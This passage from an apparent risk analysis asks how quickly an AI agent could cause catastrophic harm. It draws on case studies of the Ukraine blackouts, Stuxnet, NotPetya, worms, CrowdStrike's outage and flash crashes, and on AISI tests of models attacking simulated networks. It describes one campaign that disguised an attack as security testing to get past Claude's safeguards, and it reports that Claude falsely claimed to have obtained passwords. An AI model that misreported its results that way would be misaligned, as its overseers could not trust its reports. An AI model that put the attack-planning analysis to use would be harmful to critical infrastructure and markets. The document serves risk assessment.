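| Ukraine, 2015 | More than six months, probably nine | About 45 minutes | About 20 | 225,000 customers without power | Six hours for power, almost a year for automation |
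| Ukraine, 2016 | At least six weeks, possibly eleven months | Perhaps 45 seconds, by software | Unknown | Part of Kyiv without power | About an hour |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | At least nine months | About seven and a half hours | Unknown | $101 million | $15 million of $81 million back after three years |
| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | More than two years | Never reached | One online identity, perhaps several people | None known | Developers found the code in time |

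The preparation times are mostly minimums, since investigators can date the earliest trace an attacker left but not the planning before it.

### What the months went on

The attackers who caused the blackout in Ukraine had gained access more than six months earlier, so a large part of their preparation came after they were inside. The three electricity companies used three different control systems, and the attackers had to learn to operate each one. E-ISAC and SANS considered the attackers' long study of the target their greatest strength, ahead of their tools or technical expertise. This is a problem for the simplest version of the access argument, which equates having a password with knowing how to use the access it gives.

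Testing also took time, and sometimes a lot of equipment. Langner argues that nobody could have made Stuxnet work without testing it on a full working copy of an Iranian centrifuge cascade filled with uranium gas. E-ISAC and SANS were highly confident that the 2015 attackers had tested their methods beforehand, probably on similar devices of their own.

*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, including a large part spent on the working copy. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed would save most of this money. Langner therefore rejects the common view that only states could carry out such attacks. He thinks later attackers would choose easier targets, such as power plants and chemical works, many of which use equipment from the same few suppliers.

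The attackers did no work for much of the preparation time. The thieves' accounts in the Philippines needed no attention for nine months. Slowik's records of the 2016 attack show a minute of activity on 1 December, then very little until 12 December, when the attackers explored the network for about two hours. They spent the next few days checking their access and put the final software in place on 16 and 17 December. The work seems to have come in short bursts, though the records are incomplete and Slowik infers from how much the attackers already knew on 12 December that they had studied the network earlier.

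The final strike in 2015 could also be split among many workers. It took twenty people 45 minutes, a total of 15 hours of labour. One person could not have done it in that time, but twenty instances of a model might.

Someone still has to keep the plan together, and if an operation needs the same agent throughout, this is the task that would require it. But at least one operation, Stuxnet, probably changed hands. Langner infers from its two versions that a small group of control-system specialists made the early one and that a much larger organisation had taken over by 2009. The later version was simpler and much easier to detect. The hand-off might have caused this, although Langner suspects that the new managers had simply become less worried about discovery.

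Of these cases, XZ Utils is the strongest evidence that a two-year plan may not need a two-year horizon. Each piece of Tan's work was small, such as a correction to the code or a reply to another developer, and the project's public records held most of the information needed for the next piece. For example, research!rsc shows that in June 2022 the founder, Lasse Collin, answered complaints about slow progress by mentioning that Tan might have a bigger role in future. Whoever was behind the name had to remember the purpose and stay in character, and a page of notes would be enough for both. Nobody has established whether Tan was one person or a team taking turns.

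Fitting the attack to its target looks harder to divide into shorter tasks. Langner describes the early Stuxnet as so intricate that a slight oversight, or a change in how Iran arranged its centrifuges, would have made it ineffective. Its designer had to understand the physics of the machines, their controllers and the safety system at the same time. How many hours this took is unknown. It is probably the best candidate in the five cases for a task that takes weeks or more and cannot be divided, and much of the work followed from the decision to stay hidden.

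### Whether AI shortens the preparation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested part of this directly with an exercise called The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over an imitation company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

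AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before. Cooling Tower is closer to what the attackers faced in Ukraine.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true rate of 45% would quite often score either 3 or 6. A 16-hour time horizon also implies roughly that rate, since all three curves fitted to METR's data give a 42% to 45% chance of finishing a 20-hour task. The simulated attack therefore suggests that METR's horizon carries over to this kind of work, at least when nobody is defending against the attack, but it doesn't show that the model is better at hacking than METR's software tasks would predict.

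The simulated network used to test Claude Mythos had no active defenders and no security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* takes the result to mean that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, but a test without defences can't show whether it can. The Decoder reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

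Without defenders, each step is easier, and a model could also start again freely after a failure. With a 60% chance per attempt, it would have an 84% chance of success within two attempts and 94% within three. On a real network, each failure might alert the owner. The exercise's designers also built in a route to the end, while an intruder in a real company might spend weeks on a route that leads nowhere.

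Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign against real targets that used its Claude model. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

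That figure is Anthropic's estimate about its own product, and outsiders cannot check it against the underlying records. Anthropic could observe what the group did through Claude but not what it did elsewhere, so it may have underestimated the human share of the work. The percentage also doesn't measure how difficult each side's work was. People chose the targets and disguised the campaign as legitimate security testing to get past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which would matter more in an attack nobody was checking.

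Even if the share is accurate, people would still have to do 10% to 20% of the labour, so AI could cut the total by a factor of five to ten at most, however fast it worked. Nine months of full-time preparation would shrink to four to eight weeks at best. That saving applies only to labour. Working faster would not have made the Philippine accounts look older, and Collin would probably still have needed months before he trusted a stranger with his project.

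AI will probably save the most time in gaining access and learning how a system works, since models read documents quickly and AISI's exercises consist mostly of these tasks. It should save less in testing on physical equipment. An AI system also wouldn't need to hurry, as long as something preserves its plan. Shorter preparation may therefore do less to help one patient attacker than to increase the number of attackers able to prepare at all.

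### How far the cases support each side

The five cases are good evidence that an agent starting with nothing faces a long project. In each one, the attackers needed weeks or months, and most of them seem to have had a government's money and staff. The sample is somewhat skewed, because investigators study elaborate attacks more closely than crude ones. Self-spreading malware such as NotPetya can also do more damage with less attention to each victim.

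The cases are weaker evidence that one person or AI system has to work on an attack throughout the months of preparation. The attackers spent long stretches waiting, different people could do some of the work, and the Stuxnet operation seems to have continued through a change of management. Stuxnet kept running after August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider cut the attackers' connection to it. Langner adds that the attackers had no way to call it off.

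The 2016 blackout in Ukraine is the clearest case of an attack that took little judgment to carry out once it was prepared, since the attackers could leave it to a timer. An agent that a grid company employed to operate its substations would already have access and would have learned the system on the job, so it would start roughly where the attackers stood on 17 December, the day of the blackout. An agent with the same password but no experience of the grid would be closer to where they stood on the day they broke in. When system owners assess how much of an attack's preparation is already done, they should therefore count what an agent has learned about the system as well as its permissions.

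None of the five operations came close to a catastrophe, though, and lack of time was not the reason. The Bangladesh Bank theft took a tenth of the $1 billion threshold in the state laws. Ukraine's crews could close the switches by hand. Langner doubts that destroying all 4,000 centrifuges running at Natanz would have delayed Iran for longer than Stuxnet did, because the plant had another 5,000 in stock. Even if an AI agent skipped the preparation, its victims could still make repairs.

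Attackers may also be increasingly able to reuse their preparation. Lee and Conway argue that differences between industrial sites used to protect them, because attackers had to start again at each one, and that companies are now giving up this protection by standardising their equipment. They say the Ukrainian attacks were specific to their sites, while Pipedream, a set of attack tools that Dragos and its partners found before anyone had used it, could work in almost any industry. Lee's company sells protection against such tools, so he has an interest in the warning. If he and Conway are right, months of work by one group could be used in many attacks, and an agent that obtained the tools would have much less left to do.

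## Malware and faulty updates that spread worldwide within minutes or hours

Stuxnet, the Ukrainian blackouts and the Bangladesh Bank theft each hit one organisation or a few, and the attackers had to study each target. Other actions reach thousands of organisations at once because they spread through systems that somebody else built. A malicious program can copy itself from computer to computer across the internet. A software company can send a file, faulty or not, to all its customers through its update service.

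In both cases the spread continues after the person or agent that started it has stopped acting. An agent might need only minutes to release such a program or file, and switching the agent off an hour later would not recall the copies already sent out.

### How self-spreading programs grow

Security researchers call a program that copies itself across a network without human help a worm. Every infected computer looks for others to infect, so at first the number doubles at regular intervals. Later, more and more attempts hit computers that already have the worm, and growth slows. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe this with an equation that epidemiologists use for infections:

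di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable computers, and β is the rate at which one infected computer reaches vulnerable ones. While i is tiny, the worm doubles about every 0.69/β units of time. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve

i(t) = e^(β(t−T)) / (1 + e^(β(t−T)))

where T is the moment when the worm has reached half of the vulnerable computers. A worm that starts on one computer needs log₂N doublings to reach half of N computers, and about 3.2 more to reach 90%. Ten times as many targets would therefore add only 3.3 doublings. If the worm picks addresses at random, extra targets even speed it up, because more of its attempts succeed.

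The equation fits slow worms well. When Code Red spread in July 2001, the number of infected computers doubled about every 37 minutes. With that doubling time, the equation gives 13.3 hours to infect 90% of a population of 360,000 computers, and Code Red infected almost 360,000 in fourteen hours. Luck in the first few infections can make a large difference. In simulations of a similar worm by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, the average outbreak had reached 55% of its targets after four hours, but one in twenty outbreaks had passed 80%.

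### SQL Slammer and the ten-minute outbreak

The equation leaves out the capacity of the network, which mattered for the fastest worm of its time. SQL Slammer began infecting computers that ran a Microsoft database program shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* by counting the worm's attempts to reach large blocks of internet addresses that they monitored. They estimated that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in half an hour, which they treat as a minimum.

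At one doubling every 8.5 seconds, the Slammer worm would spread from one computer to 75,000 in about 16.2 doublings, or 2 minutes 18 seconds. On a logistic curve, which accounts for the shrinking number of computers left to infect, half would be infected by then and 90% after 2 minutes 45 seconds. Slammer actually took about ten minutes to reach 90%. After three minutes, its copies were together making more than 55 million infection attempts a second and competing for the same overloaded connections.

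The program was 376 bytes long, about as much text as three or four sentences. It contained two programming mistakes that limited any one copy to part of the internet. The mistakes hardly mattered because, among thousands of copies, some could reach the parts that others missed. An agent writing a program like this would have to do good enough work only once, whereas an agent running a long campaign has to keep avoiding fatal errors.

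Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every vulnerable computer. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, so the worm hit organisations that had not installed it.

The Slammer worm carried no destructive instructions, and the disruption came mostly from the traffic it generated, which cut off whole sites and crashed network equipment. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and data-entry terminals failed at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far worse if the worm had carried destructive instructions or attacked more popular software.

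### NotPetya and its ten billion dollars

NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, carried destructive instructions. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine and hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program made by a small family firm in Kyiv. Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc to file their taxes. Jack Rhysider describes entire organisations watching their networks go down within minutes in an episode of his podcast *Darknet Diaries*. NotPetya disabled about 90% of the computers at Oschadbank, a large Ukrainian bank.

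Multinational companies with offices in Ukraine also used M.E.Doc, so NotPetya reached more than 60 countries, including Russia. Some of the code that made NotPetya spread so easily came from the US National Security Agency, and a hacking group had leaked it two months before, so the attackers did not have to write it themselves.

The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion, which Bateman (2020), in *Does Your Cyber Insurance Cover a State-Sponsored Attack?*, likens to a medium-sized hurricane or a small war. The White House's public statement, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported it, said only "billions of dollars in damage". The parts that people have documented add up to less:

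- An early tally of company reports, which the Council on Foreign Relations cites, came to $1.2 billion and was still rising.
- Three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).
- Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher, traced about $4.9 billion to Ukraine and to named companies in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

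*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight publicly traded companies that NotPetya hit directly, with reported costs totaling about $1.8 billion. It compares the profits of those companies' customers with those of other firms and estimates that the customers lost another $7.3 billion.

The two figures add up to $9.1 billion, which is close to the well-known $10 billion total but doesn't confirm it. Some of the customers' lost profit probably went to competitors, so the world economy lost less than the sum, but the study leaves out Ukrainian firms, hospitals and governments. The accounts also differ on individual victims. FedEx's loss is $400 million in Crosignani and colleagues' table and $1 billion in Johansmeyer's tally. The $10 billion total is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude, but the true figure could easily be half as large.

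The NotPetya attackers were targeting Ukraine, and most of the infected computers were there, but companies in other countries bore most of the financial loss. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET was probably counting computers, because Ukraine's financial loss was at most about $560 million, or 6% of the total.

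### A worm in a public store of code

Some newer worms spread through registries where programmers share code. One of these, npm, holds packages of reusable JavaScript code that other people's software downloads automatically. Anyone who controls a popular package can therefore put code into thousands of products without contacting their makers.

In early August 2026, attackers took over the account of a developer who maintained several widely used packages. *'Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again'* (IT Pro) reports that this developer's packages had about 127 million downloads a week. The worm, which the security company Aikido called ChainDrop, stole credentials from computers that installed an infected package and used them to publish infected versions of any packages they gave it the right to change. Aikido counted 444 affected packages in 1,381 versions. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages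 with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the affected packages together had two billion installs a month.

Two billion installs a month is about 2.8 million an hour. If the infected versions had been available for one hour and every download had fetched one, there would have been about 2.8 million infected downloads. The number of infected computers would be lower, since many projects keep using an older version until someone changes it, and automated systems download the same package again and again.

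The registry's owner can also delete infected versions, which nobody could do with Slammer. npm also scans packages for malware, but *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the scan missed four releases containing an already documented version of Shai-Hulud, the worm from which ChainDrop derives.

ChainDrop caused no large-scale destruction, but anyone who received or bought the credentials it stole would have less preparation to do for another attack. Later attackers could also start from a working program, because the group behind the original worm published its source code in May 2026 and, IT Pro reports, people probably made several copies before it was taken down.

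### CrowdStrike's faulty file

The most widespread of these cases was an accident. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, software that watches customers' computers for signs of intrusion. To do this, Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system (The Independent, *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*). A fault there can stop the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

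CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company sent out a routine update containing a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Windows computers that loaded the file crashed. More than eight million devices had crashed by the time the company withdrew it, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, and the usual figure is 8.5 million. Television stations went off the air, airlines disrupted their schedules and hospitals cancelled appointments.

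An average of 109,000 computers crashed per minute over the 78 minutes, about sixteen times Slammer's average rate over its first ten minutes. The growth equation doesn't apply because the computers did not infect one another. Each fetched the file from the same source, so the company could stop the spread by removing the file. Computers that first came online after 05:27 were safe.

Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Customers restored many systems within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were online after five days and about 99% after ten. Those percentages include installations that never crashed, so the share of affected computers back online was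 lower.

Estimates of the cost are vaguer than those for NotPetya. The insurer Allianz Commercial says it may have been billions of dollars, and each billion equals about $120 per crashed computer.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon program more cautiously than its updates about new threats. New versions went through extensive tests, then to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was a threat update. Such updates went out several times a day, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024), and customers could not delay them in the same way. An automatic checker with a bug passed the file. The company had reason to trust its checks because similar files had worked without trouble in the spring. It has since promised to release these files in stages, starting with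 a small group of computers.

Faulty releases had badly damaged single firms before, including the trading company Knight Capital in 2012. CrowdStrike's case weakens the argument that owners protect any system with worldwide reach. The company sold security and had strong reasons to be careful, but it kept a fast route for updates, with weaker checks, so that it could respond quickly to new threats. The small Kyiv software firm that made M.E.Doc probably had fewer resources to protect its update server.

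### What the position supplied

| Case | What carried it | Time to spread | Reach | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer, 2003 | Its own copying between database programs | About ten minutes | At least 75,000 computers | No destructive instructions |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Updates to tax software, then its own copying | Minutes within one network, hours across Ukraine | More than 60 countries | Rebuilding and manual work |
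| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The company's update service | 78 minutes | More than eight million computers | Quick withdrawal, and crashes that technicians could repair |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | The npm registry and stolen credentials | Not established | 444 packages | It stole credentials instead of destroying data |

An attacker without any of these carriers would have to enter each organisation separately. If it takes 200 hours to get from no access to an employee's account, the illustrative figure used here, entering 1,000 organisations would take 200,000 hours, or 100 work-years. CrowdStrike's customers had already installed its software, given it deep access to Windows and agreed to accept new files several times a day. An employee sending a routine update could rely on all of this, and an agent doing the same job could too.

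The deliberate attackers also had to gain access, which meant breaking into one company for NotPetya and taking over one person's account for ChainDrop. Neither is trivial, but each takes far less work than thousands of separate intrusions. An accident doesn't require this step, because the owner has already given someone access, and the harmful action looks like ordinary work until the computers fail.

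Control of an update system doesn't give an attacker knowledge of the targets. The same instructions can disable a computer in a hospital or an airline, but opening the right switches at an electricity company or damaging a particular machine takes knowledge of that site, which the attackers in Ukraine spent months gathering. A single update can therefore stop many computers quickly, but it can't easily make them do something specific and dangerous in the physical world unless they all control the same kind of equipment in the same way.

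### Why the damage stopped where it did

None of these events came near 100 million deaths, and critics think people overrate even the costliest. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, calls NotPetya a below-average cyber catastrophe. Ukraine's finance minister called the estimate that the country lost 0.5% of its annual output the "boldest assumption", and Johansmeyer could find no method behind it. Insurance researchers have proposed 0.2% to 2% of national output as the level at which a cyberattack becomes economically significant. Outside Ukraine, only two cases since 1998 had reached that level, in 2003 and 2004. Economies depend far more on computers now, so the absence of a worse event in twenty years is some evidence that the damage from such attacks is limited.

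Differences between systems did much to limit the damage. The CrowdStrike file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, or those that were switched off. WPP, a British advertising group, lost only about $15 million to NotPetya because its companies had never fully connected their systems. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers with several suppliers of the same product lost less than those with few, and that the losses did not spread to the customers' own customers. Standardising its systems saves a firm money but reduces this kind of protection.

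People also kept working without computers. The shipping company Maersk lost its entire network, and its staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand during the ten days they took to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. FedEx's European subsidiary TNT was still using manual processes six weeks later. Working by hand can be slow and expensive, but it kept goods moving.

The carriers took years to build. CrowdStrike's update system dates from the beginning of its product, M.E.Doc spread through Ukraine because of tax rules, and Slammer depended on tens of thousands of organisations having installed the same database program. An agent could not build such a carrier in an afternoon, so it could use only existing ones, and do only the kinds of harm they allow.

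None of these four cases combined CrowdStrike's reach with NotPetya's destructive intent, so they can't show what the two would do together. A crude calculation suggests the scale. Maersk lost about $300 million, or roughly $6,100 for each of the 49,000 machines it rebuilt. At that rate, wiping 8.5 million computers would cost about $52 billion. If customers' losses were four times as large, as Crosignani and colleagues found for NotPetya, the total would be around $260 billion.

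Extrapolating from Maersk may overstate the cost, since a stopped shipping line loses more per computer than most offices do. But millions of simultaneous repairs would exhaust the supply of technicians, which would raise the cost. The estimate is still above Karnofsky's $100 billion threshold and far below the $3.5 trillion in the Lloyd's scenario.

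## How a single message or program can move financial markets

Financial markets can also spread the effect of one action to thousands of organisations within minutes. Traders watch the same prices and headlines, and many of their computers buy and sell automatically. A large order or a startling piece of news is enough to influence those computers, without anyone breaking into them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

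The flash crash that briefly erased almost $1 trillion began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves if it falls. Share indices were already down more than 4% that day, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures markets.

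At 14:32 New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other traders panicked and volume rose.

The timings below come from the two regulators' findings and from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a 2010 speech by Berman, an SEC adviser. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quote the regulators' findings at length.

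| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 14:40 | Offers to buy E-minis total about 15,000 contracts, down from 100,000 that morning |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, pass over 27,000 contracts around, mostly among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 14:45:28 | Offers to buy are down to about 1,000 contracts, and the exchange's automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds |
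| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 14:40 to 15:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 14:40 |
| 15:08 | E-mini prices are nearly back where they started |

The price fell so far because too few buyers were ready. In a liquid market, people can sell quickly without pushing the price down much because other traders are ready to buy. Short-term traders, who buy and resell within the day, do much of this buying, but they do not want to hold large amounts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell. Longer-term investors had to buy the rest, and they did not react fast enough.

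Many firms then stopped trading in shares as well. SEC staff later interviewed them, and Berman says they had reached their internal risk limits or could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. At one point shares in Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, were down 23%, and buyers across the whole market were offering less than $25 million for them at that price. A minute later the shares were down 36%, and over the next five minutes they rose by more than a quarter. Ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls to a chosen price, added to the selling when there were almost no buyers.

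How much of the crash the program caused is disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 9% of trading while the program ran. The program also sold more than half of its contracts after 14:45, while prices were recovering. Berman replies that the order did its damage by changing how other traders behaved. But offers to buy had halved before the program started, so the same order on a calm day would probably have done much less damage.

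### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in installing software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. A change that Knight made in 2005 and never tested had left the old program unable to tell when it had finished filling an order.

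In about 45 minutes, Knight's servers turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they did not usually read that kind of message. Once trading began, engineers tried to find the fault while the servers kept running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made those servers malfunction too.

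The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Finextra reports that a group of investors rescued the firm, which later merged with its rival Getco. Of these cases, Knight's failure most resembles an accident with an AI agent authorized to trade. The program did no planning and needed no skill, and it could trade in Knight's name because Knight had connected it to the market years before.

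### Two false headlines

At 13:07 on 23 April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account to post that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama (KQED). The agency announced at 13:12 that the message was false (Associated Press (2013)). In between, the S&P 500 lost 0.93% of its $14.6 trillion value, or about $136.5 billion, according to a Reuters calculation (International Business Times). The index recovered and closed the day up 1.04% (International Business Times UK, *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets*).

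Many people suspected that programs that read the news and trade on it had caused the fall. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) notes that Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a think tank, had predicted a very similar event about a year earlier, in which hackers would plant a false story, automated accounts would repeat it and the market would crash. The speed of the fall is consistent with automated trading, but speed alone can't show how much of the selling came from programs and how much from frightened people.

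People certainly did much to spread a mistaken claim about US tariffs in April 2025. On Monday 7 April, share prices were mostly down 2% to 4% because of President Trump's tariffs. Somebody on X misread a remark by Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett as a sign that the president might suspend most of the tariffs for 90 days. About a minute after an early post, an account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim. The television channel CNBC then put it on screen, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC.

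Stock prices jumped on a false report that Trump would pause tariffs, then fell back when the White House denied it. The swing was $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures cited by Michigan Public (2025). Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes a swing of 8% in about half an hour. CNBC corrected the report on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact.

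CNBC told NBC News that it had shown the unconfirmed claim while trying to report on market movements as they happened. The rumour may have moved prices, prompting journalists to look for a reason, and their reports may then have moved prices further. Nobody had to break into an account. The rumour was good news, so false messages can cause large rises as well as large falls.

### Paper value, real losses and lasting damage

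The trillions in these stories are paper value. Analysts calculate a company's value by multiplying its latest share price by its total number of shares, most of which nobody sold that day. If a few shares sell for 1% less, every owner's shares lose 1% of their value on paper, and the loss disappears when the price recovers.

| Episode | Trigger | Paper value that moved | Who bore a real loss | Known lasting damage |
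|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | A $4.1 billion selling program | Almost $1 trillion, mostly back within half an hour | People who sold at the lowest prices | None to the wider economy |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One server without new code | Moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks | Knight, $460 million | Knight lost its independence |
| False tweet, 2013 | One short message | $136.5 billion, back within minutes | Traders who sold before the denial | None |
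| False headline, 2025 | One misread remark | $2.4 trillion in ten minutes | Traders who bought before the denial | None that anyone has traced to the headline |

Real losses are much smaller, and part of them is other traders' gain. The SEC found that Knight's mistake gave some traders worse prices and others better ones, so much of the $460 million Knight lost went to other people in the market. By contrast, nobody gained the equipment and working time that NotPetya's victims lost. Even counted in full, Knight's loss is less than half the $1 billion threshold in California's law.

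### What circuit breakers, price bands and trading limits stop

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The market falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Selling everywhere, for 15 minutes or, at 20%, the rest of the day | Sudden rises, and causes that are still there when trading resumes |
| Short pause in one share or contract | Its price moves too far in seconds or minutes | Chains of automatic orders that set one another off | Slow falls |
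| Price bands | An order would trade too far from recent prices | Trades at absurd prices, such as a penny for a large company's share | Heavy losses inside the band |
| Pre-trade risk limits | A firm's order is too large, duplicates another or would exceed its capital limit | One firm's runaway program | Large sales that the firm intends |

During the five-second pause in 2010, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but nothing traded until an auction set a new price. This gave buyers time to return. Prices stopped falling and began to rise at exactly that point, which is good evidence that the pause helped, although one case can't show what would have happened without it.

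In 2010, firms' own trading pauses made things worse because each firm stopped at a different moment. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. A limit that protects one company can therefore remove a buyer when the market most needs one. An exchange avoids this by stopping everyone at once.

After the 2010 crash, the SEC approved a trial of pauses for single shares that moved 10% or more within five minutes. Regulators then planned price bands, which would let a share keep trading inside a set range. The thresholds for market-wide halts are now low enough that a fall like that of 2010 would trigger one. The first halt for American index futures comes at a 7% fall (Newsquawk, 2025), and in 2010 the indices fell by 9% or 10% in all. Market-wide rules stopped trading four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker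 (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

Knight had failed to follow an SEC rule that had required pre-trade limits since 2011. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to the servers that sent its orders. Staff could watch the account grow into the billions, and no software stopped it.

### What regulators expect from AI agents

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators in different countries, published draft advice titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was using generative AI, such as language models, for fully autonomous trading. Financial companies were exploring agents that scan the news, produce trading signals and prepare orders. Older kinds of machine learning were already common in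 high-frequency trading.

The FSB lists "market correlations", the tendency of prices or firms to move together, among the weaknesses that AI could make worse. If many firms used the same few models to interpret a headline, they might all sell at once. Better models could also help, since an agent that understood the 2013 tweet might have noticed that no other news agency had reported an explosion. But checking takes time, and a firm that waits may lose money to faster firms.

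The final version, published on 15 October 2026, calls for closer human oversight of risky uses and clear rules about when an agent must get a person's approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that companies treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains access to new tools. The draft stated that it did not set an international standard, so companies can decide how far to follow it.

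An approval rule could stop an agent from placing a mistaken $4 billion order, but it wouldn't stop other firms' programs from reacting to an order a person had approved. The FSB's draft also warned against assuming that oversight works just because a person is involved, and Knight's unread emails are a good example of how it can fail.

### What could turn a shock into a crisis

A brief shock becomes a lasting crisis when falling prices force people to act in ways that keep prices down. The most familiar cause is leverage, or investing with borrowed money. Suppose a fund buys $100 billion of bonds with $10 billion of its own money and $90 billion of loans. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, the fund has $5 billion of its own money left. A lender that limits its holdings to ten times that amount will make it sell $45 billion of bonds, about eleven times the value of the 2010 selling program.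 Those sales push prices down again and may force other funds to sell.

Funding runs spread through fear instead. A bank makes long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time, so a rush of withdrawals can leave it without cash even if its loans are good. A denial might not end a run, because each depositor is safer withdrawing early if others may withdraw.

Clearing houses could spread the trouble further. They guarantee payment to both sides of a trade, using collateral from their members. If several large members failed at once and used up that collateral, firms that had met their own obligations might not get paid.

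None of the four episodes followed any of these routes. Their speed probably protected the economy, because a lender that checked the value of its collateral at the end of the day would have seen almost nothing unusual after the 2010 crash or the 2013 tweet. Knight came closest, but it found new investors and its troubles did not cause other firms to fail.

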